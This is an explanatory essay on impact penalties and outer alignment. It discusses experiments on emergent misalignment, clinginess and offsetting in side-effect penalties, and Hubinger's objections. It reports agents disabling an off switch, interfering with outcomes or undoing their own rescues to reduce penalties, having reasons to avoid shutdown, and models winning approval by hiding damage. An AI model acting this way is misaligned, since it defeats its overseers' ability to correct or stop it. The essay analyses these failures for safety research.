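Experiments on emergent misalignment in language models are a more practical test of whether an extra term in the loss can change how a model generalises. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question.

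A model that behaves badly only in the narrow field and one that behaves badly everywhere can both fit such training data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the second kind is easier to reach because it takes a smaller change to the parameters. A successful defence has to make training produce the first kind instead, much as Hubinger imagined in the footnote.

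Kaczér and his co-authors fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on flawed code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, with a separate run for each. They compared five kinds of defence:

- A KL penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model: loss = ordinary loss + λ × divergence from the original model.
- LDIFS adds a similar term for changes in the network's internal activity.
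- Persona vectors push the model's internal activity toward an "evil" pattern during training, so that training has less reason to move the parameters in that direction. Afterwards the designers remove the push.
- Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose. During training, an instruction tells the model that it is an evil assistant, and the designers later leave the instruction out.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary helpful examples, which here amounted to an extra 5% of data. In the best version, the researchers selected examples that misaligned models found much less likely than the aligned model did.

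Only the first two are penalties in the loss. The table gives some of Kaczér and colleagues' results, in percent. The first two columns come from the model trained on harmful medical advice. A good defence keeps the first figure low and the second high, since the model should learn the narrow task without becoming worse in general. The last two columns show how well models learned harmless tasks.

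| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful medical answers (the trained task) | Arithmetic with swapped symbols | School mathematics, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 20.2 | 51.3 | 29.4 | not tested |
| Persona vectors | 0.2 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 52.5 | 34.6 | 91.0 |
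| Interleaving, random examples | 4.4 | 52.0 | 28.5 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | not tested |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by 90 to 92% on each of the four datasets, while LDIFS had almost no effect. Persona vectors reduced it by an average of 96.6%, and interleaving with selected examples by 94.3%. These figures come from single runs, with another language model judging the answers. In a larger model with 32 billion parameters, 35.4% of answers were misaligned after medical training. The KL penalty reduced this to 2.5%, and interleaving with selected examples reduced it to 7.9%.

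The KL penalty sometimes stopped the model from learning. In the arithmetic task, symbols such as + and × swapped meanings, so the right answers were very unlike what the original model would have said, and the penalised model learned nothing. But the penalised model learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better than the model without a penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty hinders learning on realistic tasks. In school mathematics, the result depended on the penalty's weight. The model scored 66.3% before training, and training raised this to 87.7% with a weight of 0.1 and 78.3% with a weight of 0.3, but lowered it to 61.3% with a weight of 1.

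Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods in *Selective Generalization* and also found a consistent trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned. They had only about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these into harmful medical training data did not help, and giving them more weight helped but made the model worse at the task. A KL penalty calculated on the same examples was among the best methods. These results may differ from the interleaving results above because of the choice of examples, since Azarbal and colleagues did better when they mixed in a more varied set.

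In the second experiment, a model trained on mathematics problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding examples of correcting users about capital cities did not stop it from accepting wrong answers to the kind of problem it had trained on. Only corrections on that kind of problem did. As in CoinRun, the extra data had to show the difference between the wanted and unwanted behaviour on the relevant kind of task.

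These experiments partly support Hubinger's exception, because a term in the loss changed how models answered questions far from their training data. But KL and LDIFS penalise change in the model, whereas an impact measure penalises change in the world. A model that deletes a user's files incurs no KL penalty if the original model was just as likely to do so, and a harmless answer can incur a large one if the original model would never have given it. The KL penalty also applies more often, because any shift in the model's word probabilities triggers it, while an impact penalty applies only when the agent disturbs something.

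A KL penalty also needs an original model that already behaves well, because it can only preserve that behaviour. Even then, the protection may not last. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

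## What would a penalty have to cover to make up for a wrong reward?

Hubinger's other claim in 2019 was that an impact penalty could solve outer alignment only if it captured nearly everything people care about. To examine this claim, suppose that nothing goes wrong inside the model and the system really does maximise the specified reward minus the weighted impact. The penalty then succeeds if the highest-scoring plan is one that people would accept. In other words, every harmful plan must score lower than some acceptable plan:

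weight × (impact of harmful plan − impact of acceptable plan) > reward of harmful plan − reward of acceptable plan

When the robot chooses between breaking the vase and taking the detour at a weight of 0.5, the left side is 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2 and the right side is 10 − 9 = 1, so the condition holds.

Suppose the direct route wakes a sleeping child instead of breaking a vase, and the measure gives this an impact of 0. The left side is then 0 for any weight, so the robot wakes the child. One such gap is enough for a system that maximises its score, and a more capable system is more likely to find one because it can consider more plans.

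A penalty can also fail when the measure scores the harm correctly but the reward is much too high. If the designers enter 100 instead of 10 for the direct route, the weight has to exceed (100 − 9) ÷ 4 = 22.75 to save the vase. But any weight above 2.5 stops the robot from making an omelette, so no single weight works for both tasks. Even when a suitable weight exists, designers may not find it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe the common practice of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the system does what the designers want. They warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that one step down may take the system from doing nothing to unsafe behaviour.

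### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

Lindner and his co-authors divide the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how the system should treat everything else. Designers usually have a fair idea of the first part, because the task is why they are building the system. They are more likely to get the second part wrong, because it has to cover everything else that could happen. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for this second part. It relies on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes mostly make things worse.

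*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mathematically models what happens when designers leave the second part out. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. A robot maximizes a reward that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

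Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two because these are easier to measure. As the system optimises this reward, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

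The paper first proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase its reward. This need not be bad for people, since the lowest possible level may be tolerable.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which the result is certain to be bad. However low a level of value we pick, optimising any incomplete reward will eventually bring value down to that level or lower if two conditions hold:

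- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough.

The theorem assumes that the reward is continuous, that it always increases with the attributes it names, and that the robot pushes it toward its highest possible level. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot could optimise at least one incomplete reward without disaster being certain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, this condition holds when returns diminish, so that the value people get from spending one more unit of resources on an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

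Diminishing returns are common, so the first condition is fairly plausible. The second is more doubtful for a system with a narrow task, since a cleaning robot, for example, can do only limited damage to one office. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its limit, whereas the recommender did some good before it did harm.

### An example with three attributes

The numbers in this example do not come from the paper. Suppose people care about three attributes of the world, and the world's value is the sum of the attributes' square roots, so each attribute has diminishing returns. Each starts at 3 and cannot fall below 0, and the three can total at most 10. The reward equals the first attribute.

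| What the system must leave unchanged | Final attributes | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting point, no action) | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |
| Nothing | 10, 0, 0 | 3.16 |
| The second attribute | 7, 3, 0 | 4.38 |
| The second and third attributes | 4, 3, 3 | 5.46 |

Without a penalty, the system turns everything into the first attribute. Protecting the second attribute recovers more than half of the loss, but people would still be better off if the system had never acted. They gain only when the penalty protects both missing attributes, because the system can then use only the one spare unit of resources.

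The outcome also depends on where the attributes start. If they had started at 1 each, for a value of 3, even the unrestricted system would have left people slightly better off, at 3.16. This is why the theorem needs its condition about how far the missing attributes can fall.

The table treats protection as a strict rule, but an impact penalty only subtracts from the reward, so the system will still do harm when the gain is larger than the penalty. Suppose the penalty is a weight times any fall in the second and third attributes. Moving one unit of resources to the first attribute then adds 1 to the reward and subtracts the weight, so the penalty protects both attributes completely if the weight is above 1 and not at all if it is below 1. If the measure records falls in the third attribute at only half their true size, a weight of 1.5 protects the second attribute but not the third, because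 1.5 × 0.5 is less than 1. The system ends at 7, 3, 0 again, even though the measure detects the harm. A penalty therefore has to give each harm enough weight, as well as include it.

### What limiting impact can achieve in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result that favours impact measures. If the robot keeps every attribute missing from its reward exactly as it was, and the reward values the remaining attributes as people do, then any gain in reward is an equal gain in value. Designers would not need to know how much people care about the missing attributes, because those attributes never change.

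The result covers rewards that omit attributes, but not rewards that misvalue the attributes they include. In the three-attribute example, suppose the reward is twice the first attribute plus the second, and the penalty keeps the system from changing the third. The system will then move everything it can into the first attribute and end at 7, 0, 3, which is worth 4.38 to people. This leaves people worse off than they were at the start, even though the penalty protected everything the reward left out. To prevent this, the penalty would also have to cover the second attribute, which the reward already includes.

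Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They expect existing approaches, which restrict changes to the world as a whole, to remain difficult to implement reliably.

They also consider letting people update the reward as the robot works. On its own, this guarantees an improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people can respond. If people can update the reward and the robot also keeps the other attributes unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state. At each step, people name the attribute where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least, and the robot trades one off against the other.

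In the example, the system has reached 4, 3, 3. People could then name the first two attributes and have the system even them out to 3.5, 3.5, 3, which raises value from 5.46 to 5.47. Repeating this with other pairs brings all three toward 3.33, where value is highest, at 5.48. A penalty that protects the missing attributes can therefore give people time to correct the reward, as Turner and colleagues intended. But people still have to recognise what matters most at each step, and the system must not interfere with their corrections.

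### Which changes should count?

The model already includes a list of attributes, but designers of a real system have to decide which changes to measure. Every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and almost none of these changes matter to people.

Measuring only large objects does not solve the problem. Naiff and Goel quote a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. They conclude that a measure has to include information about what matters to people.

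One proposal is to track billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The features should be detailed enough to register anything harmful but coarse enough to ignore the movement of atoms. The measure could then be the largest expected deviation in any feature. But the designers would have to decide how large a change in air pressure counts as much as a given change in share prices, and that depends on how much people care about each.

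Designers also have to decide how to treat effects nobody can foresee. Lifting a finger may alter the weather and delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. Naiff and Goel therefore suggest counting only effects the system can predict to some extent.

Designing such a penalty becomes harder as systems get better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues point out that a system with a very accurate model of the world may predict large consequences from even ordinary movements. It will then do nothing unless the designers lower the penalty's weight, which may also permit serious harm. They discuss comparing the probabilities of events instead of single courses of events. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the robot moves, the movement would count as having no impact on storms, even if it changes the exact weather on a given day. They knew of no impact measure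 that did this in practice.

Measures based on what the agent can still achieve avoid some of these choices. Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), argued in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than making a pigeon fly off the road, so such a measure would penalise it more. The researcher Koen Holtman asked about a vehicle that has to drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He doubted that counting lost options would reproduce the definite views people have about this choice. Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably need some information about what things in the world are, but she hoped that systems could learn much of it by observation.

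Turner replied that he cared most about stopping AI systems from seizing power, which he thought might not require such information, though he accepted that preventing all unwanted side effects would. He also pointed out that breaking a vase on the other side of the planet may not affect what an agent can achieve, so AUP would not penalize it.

### Clinginess

An impact measure also needs a baseline, and a bad baseline can give a system new reasons to do harm. The simplest choice is the state of the world when the system started. Any later change then counts against the system, whoever caused it, so the system has an incentive to stop people from changing things. Researchers call this clinginess or interference.

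In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested impact penalties in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a particular square, and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the dish, every state in which it still exists becomes unreachable. With the starting state as the baseline, agents trained with relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

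The usual solution is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi then too, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. With this inaction baseline, the agent scored nearly the best possible under every penalty in the experiment.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a formal test. The test removes the task reward, so the agent receives only the term meant to prevent side effects. If any behaviour then scores higher than the baseline behaviour, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

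Their own method gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks that people might want later. With this bonus alone, the agent fails the test by taking the sushi, because a future task might involve it. They changed the method so that the agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it could also have done that task after following the baseline. They prove that the revised bonus creates no incentive to interfere when the outcome of every action is certain.

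Chance makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if this happens, but it should not break the vase itself if it doesn't. The baseline therefore has to match what would have happened on that occasion without the agent, rather than an average over both possibilities. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

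The inaction baseline also includes a judgement about responsibility. In the discussion below her post, Vika said that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. If somebody dies while the system does nothing, the death is not part of the system's impact. Designers also have to decide whether to count people's reactions to the system. Counting them gives the system an incentive to control how people react, but if they are left out, the system can avoid the penalty by getting a person to break the vase.

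Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so the penalty compares each action with a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues note, a system driving the car would then get no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. The designers could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but then they have to work out what safe behaviour is for each task.

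### Offsetting

Penalizing differences from what would have happened without the agent creates another problem, called offsetting. The agent may undo the good it has just done, because its success also adds to the penalty.

In another of the team's experiments, a vase on a moving conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent receives a single reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty at every later step while the vase is intact. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back. Several versions of the penalty produced this behaviour with the inaction baseline, although an agent with no penalty almost always left the vase safe.

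Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how designers write rewards. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt. They want the task done for its consequences, here an unbroken vase, but for most tasks they cannot list and reward every consequence. The penalty then treats the unrewarded benefits as side effects.

The baseline in AUP prevents this because it compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. From then on, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to put it back. With every penalty that used this stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase safe.

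A simple version of the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline includes the broken vase before the damage occurs. To prevent this, designers can have the system predict what would happen if the agent dropped the vase and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if the agent never dropped it. The penalty for the damage then applies when the agent lets go.

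Even so, the agent has no incentive to prevent damage it has already been penalized for. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to leave a house, and opening the door will let in wind that knocks over a vase unless the agent then closes the door. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. Closing the door afterward doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves it open. In a more serious case from Krakovna's post, a car that has picked up speed will keep going by default, so the penalty gives the agent no incentive to brake for a pedestrian.

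Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier. Designers want the agent to close the door but not to undo the rescue of the vase. The penalty cannot distinguish these cases by the size of the change, because they differ in whether the change was part of the task's purpose. Naiff and Goel think it is usually fine for a system to reverse a recent change, but reversing an old one may do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

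Researchers have suggested several ways to separate the two kinds of offsetting:

- Designers could return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent for as long as the task remains done. An agent that earns reward at every step while the vase is intact has a reason to keep it intact, and it would still close the door.
- If rewards are rare, designers could restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. The rescued vase would then become part of the new baseline.
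- If designers have a map of what causes what, they could forbid the agent from reversing the consequences of reaching its goal and let it reverse everything else.

Krakovna and her co-authors favour the first method. They argue that a reward should already describe what the agent is supposed to achieve, even if it cannot list everything the agent should avoid. This is reasonable for the vase, but Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. The third method also needs a clear goal, and Lindner and colleagues leave extending it to other tasks as an open problem.

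All three methods rely on the reward, or a map of causes, to identify the benefits that the agent should preserve. The penalty therefore depends on the designers having described the task's purpose correctly, which they may not have done if the reward is wrong.

### Good side effects

A penalty based only on the amount of change also discourages side effects that are harmless or even welcome. Lindner and his co-authors imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty would be larger for a reaction that produces a lot of harmless oxygen than for one that produces a little toxic waste.

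Suppose both reactions earn a reward of 10, but the first releases 8 tonnes of oxygen and the second releases 1 tonne of poison. Without a penalty, they score the same. With a penalty of 0.5 per tonne, the oxygen reaction scores 6 and the toxic one scores 9.5. This incomplete measure is therefore worse than none, because it makes the system choose the poison. Raising the penalty widens the gap until, above 10 per tonne, the system shuts the plant down.

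The same plant might discover a way to capture carbon dioxide at no extra cost. People would presumably want it to capture the gas, but the penalty would discourage this because the air would differ from the baseline.

If designers penalise only lost options, as relative reachability does, the system can freely create new ones, including ones that people do not want. In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch that would have stopped them from reaching their goal. Agents penalised for both gains and losses left the switch alone, but the researchers note that such a penalty is also more likely to prevent desirable changes.

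To permit carbon capture and still protect the off switch, a measure has to distinguish good gains from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues observe that a measure like AUP could do this if designers chose its auxiliary goals to reflect how much they value different effects. But the designers would have to get those values right for every situation the system might encounter, and they could make the same kinds of mistakes they made in the original reward.

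## Does a complete impact measure already contain the full objective?

Hubinger argued that if an impact measure were good enough to solve outer alignment, designers would no longer need it as a penalty. In that case, he wrote, "I don't really see what the impact measure is buying you anymore". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- To solve outer alignment, an impact measure must capture basically everything people care about.
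- Designers who had such a measure could train a system on it directly.
- Subtracting the measure from some other reward would therefore add nothing.

Hubinger left the second premise unstated. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, spelled it out in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started. Filan suspected that a workable measure would have to describe the world in much the same terms people use to judge outcomes. Getting that description might take as much human input as value learning, in which case designers could do value learning instead. He called this more of an impression than a belief.

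Turner had made a similar point in an early list of properties he wanted impact measures to have. One was that they be value-agnostic, meaning that designers could build them without information about what people value. Designers need a penalty mainly in case their attempt to teach a system the right values fails, and a penalty based on the same attempt would repeat its mistakes. He added that a robust measure that depended on values would be "value-alignment complete", meaning that anyone who could build one could also build an aligned agent by making it maximise the negative of the measure.

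Turner added the condition that the measure must show which direction is good. He no longer endorses the list as a way of grading impact measures, but the condition matters here because many measures record how much something changes, not whether it gets better or worse.

### Three measures of the same options

The kind of measure matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent can do nothing or choose A, B or C. The designers' specified reward wrongly ranks the worst option first. Each of the three measures compares an option's true value with the true value of doing nothing.

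| Option | True value | Specified reward | Size of change | Harm only | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| B | 3 | 12 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the designers penalise the size of the change. The agent chooses B if the weight is below 4, C if it is between 4 and 8, and nothing if it is above 8. For example, at a weight of 5, B scores 12 − 5 × 2 = 2 and C scores 8 − 5 × 1 = 3. No weight makes the agent choose A, because A's large benefit counts as a large impact.

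If they penalise only harm, any weight above 2 rules out B. Raising the weight further never stops the agent from acting, because A and C carry no penalty. But the agent then chooses C over A, because only the specified reward distinguishes them, and it wrongly ranks C higher. Training on the harm measure alone would not help, because A, C and doing nothing would all score the same.

With the signed change, the designers instead add the weighted change to the reward, so improvements count in an option's favour. The agent chooses A at any weight above about 1.14. The signed change equals true value minus 5, so it ranks the options exactly as true value does, and the agent would also choose A if the designers discarded the specified reward altogether. Including the specified reward can only worsen the agent's choice, as it does when the weight is low.

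Hubinger's argument therefore holds for the signed measure, which already contains the full objective. It is weaker for the measures of harm and size, since neither could replace the reward. A measure of harm gives an agent no reason to do anything useful, and a measure of size counts benefits as damage.

The other two measures would contain more of the objective if designers could also apply them with different baselines. With A as the baseline, the harm is 4 for C, 5 for doing nothing and 7 for B, which gives the complete ranking. The size measure would give the distance between every pair of options. A and B are furthest apart, doing nothing is 2 away from B, and C is 3 away from B. The order must therefore be B, nothing, C, A or the reverse. Judging that A is better than B is enough to determine which, and Turner's proviso supplies this information.

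However, a penalty only needs comparisons with its own baseline, so a measure could be good enough for a penalty without being reliable for other comparisons. The reconstruction also assumes that the measure records changes in value. If it adds up many kinds of change in the world, designers need to know whether each kind is good or bad and how much it matters.

In the discussion that Turner started, Vaniver saw some promise in asking people how different two scenarios are instead of which is better, because their answers might teach a system which features of the world matter. He doubted that this would remove the main obstacles to teaching values. He also said that if he already had a solution to alignment, he would probably use an impact measure as part of carrying it out.

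Another contributor argued that even the direction of a change can depend on the measure's time horizon. For example, somebody may later hit his head on a vase that was left intact, and that person may turn out to be the next Hitler. The contributor concluded that reducing impact is the same task as aligning an AI. That follows only if the measure has to include every remote consequence. A measure limited to effects that the system can predict would not have to account for who might later hit his head on the vase.

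### A list of what matters, without weights

Krakovna replied in the same discussion that a measure doesn't have to be value-agnostic, only easier to build than a full account of what people value. She pointed to a method that learns something like an impact measure from the initial state of the world, without further human input. She also suggested giving AUP auxiliary goals that cover a broad enough sample of what people care about, and relying on generalisation for the rest. Choosing these goals might be difficult, but she thought it unlikely to be as hard as value learning in general.

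Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had proposed something similar. Designers would assemble a large set of utility functions that together represent more or less everything people may care about. In simplified form, the penalty is

R = the largest value, over all u in the set, of | expected u if the AI is on − expected u if it is off |

The designers would not need to know how much each item matters. Suppose that overall value is a weighted sum of the items, and that the weights add up to at most 100. If no item changes by more than 0.01, overall value changes by at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, whatever the individual weights are. The list is not a full objective, because an agent trained on it alone would try to keep every item as it was. The designers would still need a reward for the agent to do useful work.

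But the list has to be nearly complete, since the earlier example with three attributes showed that protecting only one of two missing attributes can leave people worse off. Designers also have to put the items on comparable scales to tell which change is largest, which requires some of the judgements about importance that they hoped to avoid.

The largest drawback is that a limit that keeps overall value from falling by more than 1 also keeps it from rising by more than 1. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would not aim the laser that could deflect it, because saving the planet is a very large impact.

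They propose exempting the intended benefit, which designers can usually describe better than they can describe every possible harm. In the asteroid case, one AI calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and another calculates the vertical one. Each judges its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so giving that coordinate counts as having little impact. Both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other.

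A simpler exemption leaves the content of the AI's messages out of the penalty. The AI can then give useful advice, but the penalty doesn't make that advice safe. Like the remedies for offsetting, any exemption of this kind depends on the designers describing the benefit correctly.

### A boundary between acceptable and unacceptable

A measure might also only need to separate acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, without ranking them. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to track billions of features of the world works this way. The features define a box around the state the world would be in if the AI were off, and the AI has to keep the world inside that box. If the whole box lies within the range of states that are safe for people, the designers don't need to know exactly where that range ends.

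To keep the agent inside, they cap the reward but not the penalty. Suppose the reward is always between 0 and 10 and the weight is 5. A plan with an impact above 2 then incurs a penalty above 10, so it scores below 0 and the agent does better by doing nothing. In general, the agent never accepts an impact greater than the maximum reward divided by the weight. The cap also limits the damage from a reward that greatly overvalues some plan, because the reward cannot exceed 10 however wrong it is.

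A boundary contains much less than a full objective. In the illustration, it would only have to exclude B. The specified reward would still rank C above A, so the designers' ignorance would lead to a worse result than they could have had.

Drawing the boundary can also require knowing a lot about what people value. In Paul Christiano's example, the designers of a self-driving car might consider a crash tragic but acceptable, and a deliberate attempt to cover up the crash unacceptable. A measure of physical change would probably rank the crash as worse. Turner has argued in reply to such worries that an AI that does only small things should not require a full specification of human values. The two points are compatible. Restricting a system to actions close to doing nothing may require little information about values, but designers who want it to do as much as people would accept have to know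 what people would accept.

The boundary can also fail when there are many systems. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but say this would address only one problem and doesn't prove that no others remain.

### A measure that penalises too much

Naiff and Goel accept that a complete solution to value learning would also prevent unwanted side effects. But they think an impact measure may be easier to learn, partly because designers can make it err toward overstating impact. If it overstates the impact of some plans, the agent loses opportunities but does no extra harm.

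Suppose an impact measure never underestimates a plan's true impact. An agent that accepts only plans with a measured impact of at most 2 will then never have a true impact above 2. The measure can be very inaccurate about plans far beyond this limit, as long as it still scores them above 2. But the guarantee fails if the measure scores even one harmful plan too low, as with the poison in the chemical plant.

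Naiff and Goel also argue that impact may be easier to learn than value because designers can use features that people do not care about in themselves, as long as a large change in those features would come with a change in something people do care about. For example, the moon's disappearance would be a high-impact event even for somebody with no interest in the moon, because it would affect life on Earth.

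People may also agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful but disagreed about whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact too, designers can use the highest impact score that anyone gives a plan.

Each additional person can only raise the penalty, so a system that answers to many people may be allowed to do very little. Armstrong and Levinstein think that for some tasks there may be no setting that is both safe and useful. The mere news that an AI had done something might spread and influence economic policy, philosophy and the development of other AIs. If the AI can predict this, it must either do nothing or accept a large impact. Excessive caution is also safe only if doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car on a winding road.

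Greater agreement about impact also gives designers a reason to keep a penalty when their objective is already fairly good. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes a penalty on a utility function that is roughly right but may contain mistakes. Naiff and Goel compare balancing value against impact to an investor balancing return against risk. In their example, an AI could restrain a person who it believes might commit a crime. The benefit is uncertain and perhaps small, while the impact is clearly large, so the AI should leave the person alone.

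This reply to Hubinger works only if designers can judge the size of a change more reliably than whether it is good. Turner's warning about shared mistakes applies if they calculate both from the same estimate of what people value. If that estimate counts no harm in waking a sleeping child, the system would have no reason to avoid it, and the measured impact would also be zero.

### What would count as a solution?

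In the strict sense used so far, a solution to outer alignment would produce what people want, while in a weaker sense it would only have to keep a system from doing anything terrible. The first premise of Hubinger's argument is much more plausible in the strict sense. In the illustration, an agent has to choose A to give people the best result, and measuring size or harm can't correct a reward that ranks C above A.

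Hubinger's later definition of outer alignment is closer to the weak sense. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), he calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. The term is unrelated to impact measures. He calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, has goals that would make it impact aligned if it pursued them without mistakes.

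Read literally, this definition doesn't require an agent to be useful. The harm measure would satisfy it with no reward added, because an agent that optimised only that measure would choose A, C or nothing. A heavy penalty on all change would also satisfy the definition, unless people judged inaction to be bad. The measure would still have to cover everything people would object to, but not what they would welcome. If the aim is only to prevent catastrophes, it could leave out ordinary harms as well.

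In the discussion that Turner started, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, described the drawback of the lower standard. He took AUP, which tries to do without information about values, to aim only at preventing catastrophic side effects. Even if AUP succeeded, an AI using it might still cause serious harm short of catastrophe, so people could not safely use that AI to invent a better widget or advance somebody's career. They would have to reserve it for tasks that reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, where lesser harms might be worth risking. Dai added that researchers do not always make clear which standard they have in mind.

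Naiff and Goel use a test that lies between the two, borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An AI must put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level on a plate, and do nothing else. This is far beyond current technology, so an AI that managed it would be powerful as well as safe, but it would not need to know most of what people want from the future.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also looks for a middle standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* (2024). He thinks it is a mistake to require that an AI have values people would be happy to see it optimise as hard as it could. On his definition, people solve the problem if they avoid an AI takeover, get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and can get a significant part of those benefits from superintelligent agents. The agents do not have to share human values. In a revised version of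 the essay, Carlsmith notes that his definition is weaker than some others, because meeting it does not guarantee permanent safety or safety with still more capable systems.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* distinguishes "victory", in which people avoid losing control and gain the main benefits, from "costly non-failure", in which they keep control but give up those benefits. A penalty that keeps a system close to inaction could at most achieve costly non-failure.

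### Amplification

Another reason Hubinger thought a penalty would add little was that he preferred amplification, a different approach to outer alignment. In amplification, designers build the training signal from the judgement of a human who can consult copies of the model being trained. In the version he favoured, the model learns to imitate the answers the human gives with this help. As the model improves, the human gets better help and gives better answers for the model to imitate. With perfect training, the model would answer like a person who could consult other people, each of whom could consult others in turn.

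Suppose the question is how the robot should cross the room. The human could ask one copy of the model for the quickest route, another what the robot might break on the way, and a third whether anybody nearby is asleep. If the human recommends a detour, that answer already takes into account impact and everything else the human considered. Hubinger wrote in a footnote that if amplification did benefit from a measure of impact, the people and models involved should calculate it themselves.

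If designers added a separate penalty, the training loss would become

loss = difference from the human's answer + weight × impact

When the human's answer already strikes the right balance, the penalty can only pull the model away from it. Hubinger favoured imitation because he could say what a perfectly trained model would do, which is to answer as the tree of people would. Adding the penalty would also remove that advantage.

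This gives designers a reason to leave out the penalty only if the human and the copies notice the important side effects. The reason is weaker for another form of amplification, in which designers train the model to win the human's approval. Hubinger thinks it very likely that a model could exploit weaknesses in human approval. Such a model might win approval by making a damaging plan look harmless, and an impact measure that did not rely on the human's judgement might reveal some of the damage.

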